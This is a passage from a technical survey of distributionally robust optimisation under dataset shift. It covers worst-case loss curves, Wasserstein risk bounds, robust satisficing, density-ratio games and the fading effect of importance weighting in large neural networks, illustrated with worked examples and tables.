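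*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) develops such curves for existing models. The evaluator names the variables whose distribution may change and those whose distribution must stay the same. For a given fraction of the data, the method uses only these variables to select the subsample of that size with the highest expected loss, while keeping the distribution of the fixed ones unchanged. A smaller fraction allows a larger shift. The standard error of the estimated worst-case loss is roughly inversely proportional to the fraction, so the curve is least reliable for large shifts.

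Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using records of emergency patients at one hospital. They allowed doctors' decisions to order a laboratory test to change but held demographics and disease status fixed. The evaluation sample had 10,000 patients. The model's accuracy in its worst subsamples fell as the subsample fraction shrank, and in those subsamples test orders had little relation to sepsis. They concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively. A second model, trained to be stable under changes in testing, was significantly more accurate in its own worst subsamples at fractions of 0.1 and below.

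Subbaswamy and colleagues checked the curve against a second hospital with similar patients, where doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at the first hospital. On the curve, the worst subsample reached a testing rate of 23% at a fraction of 0.39. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimated worst-case accuracy at that fraction and well inside the 95% confidence interval. Because they found the fraction from the second hospital's testing rate, the check supports the curve's estimate of how much a shift of known size reduces accuracy, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the size. It also covers only one pair of hospitals.

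The curve assumes that the future will be a reweighting of situations already in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where events occur that never occur in an emergency department. Data from the emergency department therefore cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, whatever fraction is chosen.

### A bound on the excess test risk

Most theory for DRO gives either the risk under P or the worst-case risk over the set, and upper bounds of this kind only get worse as the radius grows. Li and colleagues instead bound the excess test risk under one given Q, for a type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius r. They assume that the data and the loss are bounded and that the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. With high probability,

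excess test risk of DRO ≤ L × (distance from Q to the nearest distribution in the ball)
+ (worst-case risk in the ball − risk under P, both for the model that is best under P)
+ (lowest risk under P − lowest risk under Q)
+ sampling error

The ball in this formula is centred on P. The distance term falls as the radius grows and is zero once the ball contains Q. The difference in the second line is the penalty for robustness, which rises with the radius. The gap between the lowest risks does not depend on the method and is negative when Q is harder to predict than P. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n regardless of the number of variables, because Li and colleagues bound errors in the expected losses rather than the distance between the sample and P. For ERM, they prove a similar bound that has no penalty but includes the full distance from P to Q.

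In the two-group example, L is 1 for predictions between 0 and 1. The best model under P predicts 0.1, and its risk rises by 0.8 for each unit increase in B's share. If B's true share is 0.3 and the sample is large enough to ignore sampling error, the terms are as follows.

| Assumed highest share | Distance left | Penalty | Gap between lowest risks | Bound | Actual excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
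| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.32 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The bound is lowest at the right radius, but it never falls below 0.04, even where DRO has no excess. A trainer can't compute the bound in advance because both the distance and the gap depend on Q.

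A larger radius improves the bound only while the penalty grows by less than L per unit of radius. Li and colleagues give an example where a larger radius never improves the bound. The learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 and has loss |1 − xz|, where z is always 1 in training and always a at test. ERM picks x = 1, and so does DRO at any radius r below 1, so both have the same actual risk. The distance and penalty terms in DRO's bound add up to the larger of |a − 1| and r, while ERM's bound has |a − 1| alone. DRO's bound is therefore never better than ERM's.

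### Stating an acceptable loss instead of a radius

Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not require a radius. The trainer names an acceptable expected loss τ, and the method finds the model with the smallest k for which

risk under Q′ ≤ τ + k × (distance from Q′ to the training sample), for every distribution Q′

The value of k limits how fast the loss can exceed τ as the distribution moves away from the sample. In the two-group example, the lowest possible training risk is 0.09. If the trainer accepts τ = 0.13, the method predicts t = 0.3 and k is 0.4. The risk is then 0.13 if the shares don't change and rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to B's share.

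DRO with an assumed maximum of 0.3 makes the same prediction. Li and colleagues cite a more general result by Wang and colleagues that, for convex objectives and the Wasserstein distance, DRO and robust satisficing have the same family of solutions, and each radius corresponds to some τ. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the trainer finds it easier to state a radius or a τ. Li and colleagues prove a bound for robust satisficing in which k times the distance from P to Q replaces the distance term, and the penalty is the amount by which τ exceeds the lowest training risk.

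Li and colleagues compared DRO and robust satisficing by giving both the same partial information about the shift. Suppose the trainer knows the distance from P to Q but not the direction. DRO uses this distance as its radius, and robust satisficing sets τ to the highest risk of ERM's model within that distance. DRO then has the better bound, apart from sampling error. In the two-group example, with a known distance of 0.2, DRO predicts 0.3 and has a test risk of 0.21. The highest risk of ERM's model is 0.25, and with τ set to this value, robust satisficing predicts 0.5 and has a test risk of 0.25.

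A trainer may know the direction of the shift but have to guess its distance. DRO then uses the guess as its radius, and robust satisficing sets its target τ to ERM's risk at the guessed distribution. If the guess is much too low, robust satisficing has the better bound. In the example, B's true share is 0.3. If the trainer expects it to rise only to 0.15, DRO predicts 0.15 and has a test risk of 0.233. ERM's risk at the guessed share is 0.13, and with this as τ, robust satisficing predicts 0.3, the best value for the true share. Its extra caution makes up for the low guess. With a correct guess, it would again predict 0.5.

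A better upper bound does not guarantee a lower risk, so Li and colleagues also ran simulations. In these, a shop stocked two products with an average demand of 50 each. Each unit of unmet demand cost 3 for one product and 5 for the other, and each unsold unit cost 1. They restricted the ball to normal distributions that differ only in their mean, because an unrestricted type-1 ball gives the same answer as ERM in this problem.

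When the distance of the shift was known and 500 directions were drawn at random, DRO had lower losses than robust satisficing overall. Robust satisficing did worse than ERM, and the gap widened as the shift grew. DRO ordered more of the product with the expensive shortages. The larger order reduced losses a lot when demand for that product rose and increased them by less when it did not, so DRO's advantage over ERM grew with the distance, though not in every direction.

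With a known direction, the results depended on which product's demand rose. When demand rose mainly for the product with expensive shortages and the guessed distance was far too low, both robust methods could do better than ERM, and robust satisficing could do better than DRO. When the guess was too high, DRO did better than robust satisficing. When demand rose mainly for the other product, robust satisficing got worse quickly as the guess increased, while DRO stayed close to ERM for small guesses and became worse for large ones.

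In a second simulation, ten stores ordered stock before demand rose by an unknown amount, then moved stock between stores or placed emergency orders at 30 per unit. Robust satisficing had a lower total cost than DRO when the guess was far too low. When the guess was too high and initial orders cost only 5 per unit, DRO ordered so much stock that it did substantially worse than both ERM and robust satisficing. As the price of initial orders rose to 20, DRO ordered less and could outperform robust satisficing. Overestimating the radius can therefore do harm, depending on how the method responds to the worst case.

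### Calibration by coverage

Several recent methods choose the size of a set so that a guarantee holds in a given share of cases, such as 90%. One such guarantee is containment, which means that the set includes the distribution of interest. Containment limits the expected loss of every model at once. A weaker guarantee is coverage of the mean loss, which means that one model's expected loss stays below the reported limit. This can be true even if the set misses the distribution. Schuurmans and Patrinos aim for a limit on the mean loss and obtain it through containment in a set shaped around one candidate.

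Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that a limit on the mean loss is enough for a single decision, but some users need one set for several decisions. They divide the data space into regions and give each its own transport budget, so the adversary cannot use the whole budget on an extreme change in one region. To choose the budgets, they specify a class of distributions and make the sets large enough to reach a prescribed coverage rate over that class. The rate is empirical, and they leave finite-sample guarantees to later work. Coverage also refers to the distribution that produced the sample, so the sets allow for sampling error but not for a later shift.

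Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use held-out outcomes to correct a forecast before choosing the radius around it. If only 70% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 90th percentile, the method moves the forecast's 70th percentile up to that value and applies the same map to every distribution in the set. Removing the systematic error allows a smaller radius to contain the true distribution of outcomes given the inputs. In synthetic tests and an application to power outages, Zhou and colleagues report better decisions than Wasserstein DRO produces with either the original or a refitted forecast.

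The theory covers outcomes that are single numbers in a bounded range and assumes the held-out examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest. If they come from P, the method corrects a poor model of P, but correcting for a shift to Q requires recent labelled examples from Q or from a distribution with the same relation between inputs and labels.

A radius can also cover most single outcomes while the set it defines excludes the true distribution. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trains a neural network to predict a high quantile of the forecast error and uses it as the radius. In the two-group example, a forecast of 0.1 for B's share has an error of 0.1 for members of A and 0.9 for members of B. A radius of 0.1 covers 90% of the outcomes, but it allows B's share to rise only to 0.2 and excludes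 the true share of 0.3. Covering 95% of the outcomes takes a radius of 0.9, which allows every share up to 1, and neither radius depends on how much the share is likely to change.

Guo tested the method on portfolios of 20 US stocks over 515 held-out trading days. The radius was meant to match the 90% quantile of the errors, but only 75.5% of the test errors were within it. Guo attributes the shortfall to a training objective that also favours small radii and good decisions. The portfolio earned 26.3% a year, compared with 27.5% for the same forecasts with one fixed radius and 4.6% for Wasserstein DRO centred on past returns. Most of the gain over Wasserstein DRO therefore came from the forecasts. Varying the radius from day to day made it about 30% smaller on average and slightly reduced the losses on the worst days. When Guo removed the calibration term from the training objective, the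 average radius fell from 24.3 to 1.0, no test error was within it, and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year.

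## Using partial knowledge of the density ratio

A trainer often knows more about the density ratio than a limit on its size, but doesn't know its exact value. A sample of unlabelled test inputs gives an estimate of the ratio with some error, and a census may give averages for the test population. Such knowledge can shrink the ambiguity set until DRO gives almost the same answer as importance weighting.

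### A game over bounded weights

Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, treat covariate shift as a game. The learner chooses a model and an adversary chooses weights that depend only on the inputs:

min over f of max over w of (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The weights average 1 over the training examples and have the form

w(x) = α₁k₁(x) + … + α_m k_m(x)

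Here the k_j are non-negative functions that the trainer fixes in advance, and the adversary picks each coefficient α_j between 0 and a limit M. A function k_j can mark membership in a group, such as an age range, or be a smooth bump around one point. Narrow bumps let the adversary concentrate weight on small regions, which makes the set larger.

For a given model, finding the worst-case weights is a linear program. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the whole problem is convex, and the learner can train by gradient descent with these weights, as with an f-divergence ball.

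In the two-group example, suppose the trainer can now see each person's group but must still make one prediction for everyone. The group is then an input that the model ignores, so a change in the shares is a covariate shift and the model class is misspecified. With one coefficient per group and M = 3, group B's share can range from 0 to 0.3, and the learner predicts t = 0.3.

### Narrowing the set with unlabelled test inputs

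If unlabelled test inputs are available, Wen and colleagues also require that, for a few chosen functions of the inputs, the weighted average over the training examples equal the plain average over the test inputs. Kernel mean matching also matches averages, but it returns one set of weights, while here the adversary picks the worst of all the weights that satisfy the constraints. In the two-group example, matching the share of B leaves only one possible set of weights. If 30% of the test inputs are from B, the weights must be 3 for B and 7/9 for the other group, and the game becomes importance weighting.

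Exact matching does not account for sampling error in the test inputs. For small test samples, Wen and colleagues recommend penalising mismatches instead of forbidding them. The trainer can also allow every share in a confidence interval. If 30 of 100 test inputs are from B, a 95% interval for B's share is 0.21 to 0.39, and DRO uses the upper end.

| What the trainer knows | Range for B's share | Prediction | Guaranteed risk | Risk if the share is 0.3 |
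|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 of 100 test inputs are from B | 0.21 to 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.238 | 0.218 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 test inputs are from B | 0.291 to 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.214 | 0.210 |
| The density ratio | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Only a share above the top of the interval can break the guarantee, so it fails about 2.5% of the time.

A trainer with 100 test inputs could also treat the estimate of 0.3 as exact and use importance weighting. The risk would be 0.21 if the share were exactly 0.3, but the worst-case risk over the interval would be 0.246, compared with 0.238 for DRO. The minimax regret prediction is the midpoint of the interval, which here is the same as the importance weighting prediction. As the test sample grows, all three predictions converge on the true share.

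### A test for whether weighting can help

Weighting is unnecessary if one model in the class has the lowest risk under every distribution in the set. Wen and colleagues call such a model a dominant strategy. A correct model is one example, since it is best at every input. However, a dominant strategy only has to be best on average under each weighting the adversary can choose.

They proved that if a dominant strategy exists, ERM's model is also one, provided that equal weights lie in the interior of the adversary's set. The proof subtracts the risk of a dominant model g from the risk of ERM's model f under each weighting. The difference is never negative, because g is dominant, and it is zero at equal weights, because f minimises the equally weighted risk. It is also linear in the adversary's coefficients, so if it were positive for some weighting, a small step from equal weights in the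 opposite direction would make it negative, which is impossible. The difference is therefore zero for every weighting in the set, so f is also dominant.

The trainer can therefore compare the worst-case loss of ERM's model with that of the robust model, which has the lowest in the class. If ERM's is higher, no dominant strategy exists. In the two-group example with shares from 0 to 0.3, the worst-case loss is 0.25 for ERM's model and 0.21 for the robust model. So for at least one test distribution in the set, some other model is better than ERM's, and weighting would find it if the trainer could estimate the ratio accurately. The comparison doesn't show whether the actual test distribution is one of these. If B's share stays at 0.1, ERM's prediction is still the best.

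Weighting may still reduce the risk when ERM and DRO have equal worst-case losses. If the two groups were equally common in training, ERM and DRO would both predict 0.5 and have a risk of 0.25 whatever B's share, so the test would find no difference. But if B's share fell to 0.3, weighting would reduce the risk from 0.25 to 0.21. Wen and colleagues consider such cases contrived and found none in their experiments, although this one requires only balanced training data.

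The result also depends on how powerful the adversary is. The test will never find a difference if the adversary is weak enough, but it will always find one if the adversary is strong enough, because no model is exactly right on real data. The trainer therefore has to choose functions k_j that reflect plausible shifts. If the test finds a difference, the trainer can weight the examples or switch to a more flexible model class.

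Wen and colleagues tried the test on simulated data with 500 points and a linear model. The two worst-case losses were close when the true relation was linear and clearly different when it was cubic. They then used eight classification data sets, the survival times of 1,523 cancer patients, and a data set on the fuel consumption of cars from three cities. For the cars, they trained on one city and tested on each of the other two. With linear models, the losses differed significantly only for the cars and for a classification data set on liver disorders. Neither difference remained significant with a more flexible class of models based on Gaussian kernels.

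They also checked whether weighting lowered the loss on shifted test data. It did for the cars and the liver disorders, where their own game with matched averages did about as well as KLIEP and other established methods. On the other data sets, weighting did not significantly lower the loss and sometimes raised it. This agrees with the test, but some of the agreement comes from how they made the shifted test sets for the classification data, which was by keeping mainly the examples to which the adversary gave high weights. The better evidence comes from only two data sets, the cars, which had a natural shift, and the cancer patients, whom they split by sex or stage of disease.

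### Nearly correct model classes

A class that is only slightly misspecified can contain a model with low error under any test distribution, but ERM without weighting may choose a different one. Wen and colleagues give the example of a curve that some straight line follows to within a small distance ε at every input. Because such a line exists, they expect little benefit from weighting. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies this case when the trainer knows only that no input becomes more than C times as common at test time.

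Suppose ε = 0.1, C = 25, and the class contains two models. The steady model is off by 0.1 at every input, so its squared error is 0.01 under any distribution. The uneven model is exactly right on 96% of the training distribution and off by just under 0.5 on the remaining 4%. Its average squared error in training is just under 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, so ERM picks it if the sample is large enough. If all the test inputs come from the 4%, its error is almost 0.25, nearly 25 times that of the steady model. Amortila and colleagues proved that ERM's error can come arbitrarily close to Cε² in this way, even with unlimited data. Importance weighting with the true ratio would pick the steady model, because it would count only the 4%.

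They propose disagreement-based regression, which needs no information about the test inputs. It compares each model f with every other model g, using only the inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ:

min over f of max over g of the average of [(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²] over training examples with |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ

Examples where the predictions are closer than τ count as zero. With τ = 3ε = 0.3, the 96% of inputs where the two models differ by only 0.1 drop out. On the other 4% the steady model is much more accurate, so the method picks it. If the class contains N models, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared error under Q, not counting noise in the labels, is at most

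17ε² + a constant × C log(N/δ)/n

The limit C now multiplies only the sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. With unlimited data, the new bound is 0.17 in the example, while ERM's error is almost 0.25. But when C is below 17, ERM's bound of Cε² is lower than the new one. Amortila and colleagues can reduce the factor of 17 to 10, but the sampling error then shrinks more slowly.

The method's main drawback is computational. The threshold makes the objective neither smooth nor convex, and Amortila and colleagues say it doesn't appear to be tractable. The result also requires some model in the class to be close to the truth at every input. If a model is close only on average under P, its errors may be concentrated where the test inputs are. In general, no method that has to choose a model from the class can then avoid the amplification.

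### Caution where training data are scarce

The trainer may know or estimate the density ratio but doubt that a few training examples can show how labels behave in regions that become common. Importance weighting gives these examples the most influence. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, describe an alternative, which they first proposed in 2014. The input distribution is fixed at that of the test inputs, and the adversary chooses the probabilities of the labels at each input:

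min over f of max over label probabilities of E_Q[−log f(y|x)]

The adversary's labels must reproduce certain averages from the training data, such as the average age of patients who are ill. Under covariate shift, the true label probabilities meet this condition apart from sampling error, so the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the test loss.

The solution has the form

f(y|x) proportional to exp( [P(x)/Q(x)] · θ·φ(x, y) )

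where φ lists the quantities whose averages must match and θ their learned coefficients. The factor P(x)/Q(x) is the reciprocal of the density ratio. Suppose that there are two labels and that θ·φ is 2 higher for "ill" than for "healthy". At an input that is equally common in training and test, the predicted probability of illness is 88%. If the input is four times as common at test, the difference shrinks to 0.5 and the probability falls to 62%. If it is half as common at test, the probability rises to 98%. The model is therefore least confident where it has the least training data relative to the test inputs.

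With many input variables, most test inputs lie in regions with little training data, so this method may give nearly equal probabilities to all labels almost everywhere. To make the predictions less uniform, Liu and Ziebart introduce another distribution, G, which represents how far the patterns in the training data are assumed to extend. They weight the training averages by G(x)/P(x) and replace the factor in the solution by G(x)/Q(x). This is the original method if G equals P, while if G equals Q, the factor is 1 everywhere and the method is equivalent to importance weighting.

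In a simulation with two input variables and 5% noise, Liu and Ziebart moved G in steps from P to Q. The test loss fell at first, then rose when G reached Q and the model became confident everywhere. An intermediate G was best, but the trainer has to choose it without test labels. The trainer can also choose a separate G for each set of features, for instance if only some measurements are likely to shift.

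### Weighting only what a regression misses

Lam, Li and Prusty (2019), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, use "robust" in a different sense. Their method has no ambiguity set and has the same form as the doubly robust correction of Kato and colleagues. To estimate the average outcome under Q, they fit a regression g on training data and compute

average over training examples of ŵ(x) · (y − g(x)) + average over test inputs of g(x)

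The residuals y − g(x) are usually smaller than the outcomes, so large weights add less noise. Replacing outcomes with losses turns the formula into an objective for training a model.

In the two-group example, a regression that uses the group predicts every outcome exactly, so all the residuals are zero and the estimate of t is the share of B among the test inputs. With 100 training examples and 10,000 test inputs, the expected excess test risk is about 0.00002, compared with the earlier figure of about 0.005 for weighting alone.

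Lam and colleagues proved convergence rates when the weights come from kernel mean matching, the ratio is bounded and the true regression function is less smooth than the functions the kernel can represent. The rates depend on a smoothness parameter θ. For θ = 2, the error shrinks as n^(−1/4) with weights alone and n^(−1/3) with weights and regression combined, where n is the size of the smaller sample. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data with weights alone and 8 times as much with the combination. With regression alone and plenty of test inputs, it takes about 100 times as much training data. Reaching the faster rate requires tuning the regression to θ, which is unknown in practice, but a default setting still matches the rate of weights alone.

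The gains in their experiments were modest. When they fitted a straight line to a cubic relation, the combined method usually came closest to the best slope for the test inputs. On breast cancer data with an artificial sampling bias, it had the lowest test error in five of six settings. In simulations with ten input variables, it had the lowest mean squared error in four of six settings, but in five of the six its error was within 0.005 of the error of kernel mean matching.

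### Known averages of the test population

Official statistics may give the average age of a test population without describing individuals. Sutter and colleagues take Q to be the distribution closest to P that agrees with such facts.

Suppose that a third of the training patients are aged 30, a third 50 and a third 70, and that the test patients have an average age of 42. A classifier misclassifies 10% of the patients aged 30, 20% of those aged 50 and 40% of those aged 70. Many age distributions have the right average, and the table shows the closest one to P and the two extremes.

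| Distribution | Aged 30 | Aged 50 | Aged 70 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 23.3% |
| Average age 42, lowest error | 40% | 60% | 0% | 16% |
| Average age 42, closest to training | 55% | 29% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Average age 42, highest error | 70% | 0% | 30% | 19% |

If the trainer didn't know the average age and allowed any mixture of the three ages, they could guarantee only an error rate of at most 40%. Knowing the average reduces this to 19%. Sutter and colleagues instead use the average to choose a specific density ratio, that of the closest distribution. Its weights are proportional to exp(−z · age), where z is about 0.032, so the weight falls by about 3% for each year of age.

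Sutter and colleagues justify the choice with a theorem about large samples. If a large sample from P had an average in the known range, a typical member of it would approximately follow the closest distribution. This is a good model of a test population that differs from P by chance, but real shifts have causes that may produce a different distribution with the same average. They also show that every Q whose support lies inside that of P is the closest distribution when the known average is that of the logarithm of the density ratio, but a trainer would already need to know the ratio to choose this function.

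The assumption matters most when the known facts are vague. If the trainer in the two-group example knows only that B's share is between 0.21 and 0.39, the closest distribution to P has a share of 0.21. With a large sample and a small radius, the method predicts about 0.21 and reports a risk limit of about 0.166. If the true share is 0.3, the risk is 0.218, which exceeds the reported limit even though the test distribution is in the set the trainer described. DRO over the whole interval predicts 0.39, and its limit of 0.238 holds.

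In simulations of covariate shift, the method of Sutter and colleagues had a lower average test risk than ERM. It did about as well as importance weighting with the true ratio, and its results varied less between samples. Sutter and colleagues also trained a heart-disease classifier on only 20 patients, all from the oldest fifth of the men in a data set of 303 people. They gave the method the average of every variable over the full data set, to within 0.001, including the share of people with the disease. For some radii, the classifier's errors were comparable to those of a model trained on all 303 people. Few trainers would know the averages that precisely, and the experiment does not show that a trainer could have picked those radii in advance.

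### Combining several sources

Two recent methods combine partial knowledge from several places. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) extends the conditional set of Guo and colleagues, in which the only uncertainty is how the sources' label relations are mixed. The method also lets each input move by up to a fixed distance, because a small sample of test inputs may be unrepresentative. It can also limit how far the mixture differs from a reference mixture.

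In the earlier example of two hospitals, the sources' illness rates by age implied that between 20% and 30% of the test patients are ill. If the trainer knows that hospital 2's share of the mixture is between 25% and 75%, the range narrows to 22.5% to 27.5%. The prediction falls from 0.30 to 0.275 and the guaranteed risk from 0.21 to 0.199.

When all the labelled data come from one source, Kim and colleagues draw random subsamples and treat each as a separate source. This works only if the subsamples differ enough. In the two-group example, the share of B would typically range from 0 to about 0.2 across ten subsamples of 20 people. With 1,000 people in each, the shares would all be close to 0.1, and the resulting set would exclude a test share of 0.3. Kim and colleagues report better results than existing methods on image classification, especially when test inputs were very scarce.

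*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate ambiguity set from each data source and takes the worst case over the distributions that lie in all of them. The sets can be of different types. For example, one can be a Wasserstein ball built from a related population's data, and another can use a noisy published statistic to bound an average.

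Suppose the sample of 100 test inputs gives a range of 0.21 to 0.39 for B's share, and a health authority's statistics give 0.15 to 0.33. Both ranges are right only if the share is between 0.21 and 0.33, so DRO predicts 0.33 and guarantees a risk of at most 0.221. With a single set covering both ranges, it would predict 0.39 and guarantee at most 0.238. But if each range has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that both are right may be as low as 90%. If the authority's statistics are out of date and the true share is 0.38, predicting 0.33 has a risk of 0.238, which is above the 0.221 bound.

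With many variables, finding the worst case over several sets is hard. For Wasserstein balls around samples, the known exact methods involve every combination of one example from each source, so three sources with 1,000 examples each produce a billion combinations. Even deciding whether any distribution lies in all the balls is NP-hard in general. Şen and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on the worst-case risk, which keeps the guarantee valid but may make it looser. The size of the computation grows in proportion to the total number of examples. They proved that their bound is at least as tight as the bounds from two common ways of merging the sources into one set.

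In their experiments, the bound was close to the exact value wherever they could compute that value. When they trained a classifier from noisy averages and histograms, combining the sets roughly halved the gap to the best achievable result, compared with using a single set.

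## Large neural networks and mislabelled data

Weighting the training examples changes the trained model when it cannot fit them all, because the weights determine which examples it gets wrong. A large neural network can often fit its whole training set. Its training loss is then close to zero under any weights, so importance weighting, DRO and ERM may all produce the same network. Mislabelled data causes a separate problem for worst-case training, which gives the most weight to the largest losses, because wrong labels produce large losses.

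### How the effect of weights fades

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, never reaches zero, so once a classifier gets every training example right, training lowers the loss further by scaling up its scores.

Suppose the model in the two-group example can see an input x, which is 0 for everyone in A and 1 for everyone in B, while new people may have values in between. The model predicts outcome 1 when wx + b is positive. For a large slope w, the boundary with the lowest loss is at about

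x = 0.5 + log(s_A/s_B) / (2w)

where s_A and s_B are the groups' shares of the total weight. These are 0.9 and 0.1 for ERM, and 0.7 and 0.3 with importance weights for a test share of 0.3. At w = 10, the boundaries are 0.61 and 0.54. At w = 100, they are 0.511 and 0.504. Both approach the midpoint, which is the boundary furthest from the nearest training examples (the maximum-margin boundary). The slope grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the difference can last a long time.

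Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that linear classifiers behave this way on data that a line can separate. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether realistic networks do too. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 images of cats and 5,000 of dogs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change this, because the network fitted the wrong labels too.

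Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. Fine-tuning normally lasts three or four epochs, but with the more extreme importance weights the predictions took over 100 epochs to stabilise. The weights can therefore still matter in ordinary fine-tuning, which ends before their effect has faded.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton point out that the effect of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which they knew of no principled way to choose. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change.

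Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, used margins to give a formal account of how the effect of importance weighting fades during training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments and again found a strong effect early in training that then faded.

### Group DRO with and without strong regularisation

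Sagawa and colleagues found a similar problem with group DRO in 2019. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. They also fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. With standard settings, both ERM and DRO classified at least 99% of every training group correctly. The table shows test accuracy in the worst group.

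| Data | ERM, standard | DRO, standard | ERM, strong L2 | DRO, strong L2 | ERM, early stopping | DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | not reported | not reported | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, DRO hardly improved results on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it improved them by 17 points, even though the networks trained with and without DRO both fitted the training set perfectly. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions on every training example but different predictions on new ones.

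The strong L2 penalty, 1,000 to 10,000 times the default, kept the networks from fitting every example, so reducing errors on one group meant accepting more on another. DRO then avoided the high error that ERM produced on the smallest group. Early stopping had a similar effect. On BERT, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not. DRO's average accuracy was at most about three points below ERM's.

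The gaps in the table exaggerate the benefit of DRO, because regularisation made ERM worse. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately, choosing the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and added a method that samples every group equally often.

| Data | ERM | Equal group sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
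| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Fixed weights achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but none on MultiNLI. The tuning also required group labels for the validation data, which a trainer may not have.

Regularisation did not remove all the overfitting to small groups. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Adding the earlier correction of C/√n_g to each group's loss raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

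### When reweighting ends at the ERM solution

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that the weights on training examples can have no effect on the final model, even if they change during training, as they do in DRO. The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared error and more coefficients than training examples. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients, and the weights change only those multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination of them fits every label, so all weightings that drive the training loss to zero from the same starting coefficients produce the same final coefficients.

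For example, let a member of A have input (1, 0, 1) and label 0, and let a member of B have input (0, 1, 1) and label 1. Starting from zero, training can only reach coefficients of the form

a(1, 0, 1) + c(0, 1, 1)

Fitting both labels requires 2a + c = 0 and a + 2c = 1, so a = −1/3 and c = 2/3. The coefficients are (−1/3, 2/3, 1/3) whether B's weight is 0.1 or 0.9. Other coefficients, such as (0, 1, 0), also fit both labels, but no choice of weights leads to them.

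Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks, whose training resembles that of a linear model. If the step size is small and the example weights converge to positive values, the difference between the predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network goes to zero as the width grows. For classification with the logistic loss, they showed that reweighted linear models converge to the maximum-margin classifier, as ERM does.

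They also showed that a weak L2 penalty is not enough. For squared error, if the penalised network's training loss is below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a constant times √ε, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the network gets wider. In a test on six images of digits, ERM, importance weighting and group DRO reached the same coefficients with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, their coefficients differed, but none of the three methods could fit the training data.

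These theorems describe models after very long training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results for such wide networks may not hold for ordinary ones. The theorems also do not cover models that cannot fit their data, such as the single prediction t in the two-group example. Large language models are outside the theory's main case too, because they are often trained on most of their text only once or a few times.

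### Changed losses and retrained last layers

Whether the weights' effect fades depends on the loss. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the score grows, so a small shift of the boundary can offset even a large weight. Zhai and colleagues describe a loss from Wang and colleagues that falls only as a power of the score. If the loss in the example with the input x eventually falls as 1/score, the best boundary for any large given slope is at about 0.75 with ERM's weights and 0.60 with importance weights. The proof that the weights keep their effect covers linear classifiers.

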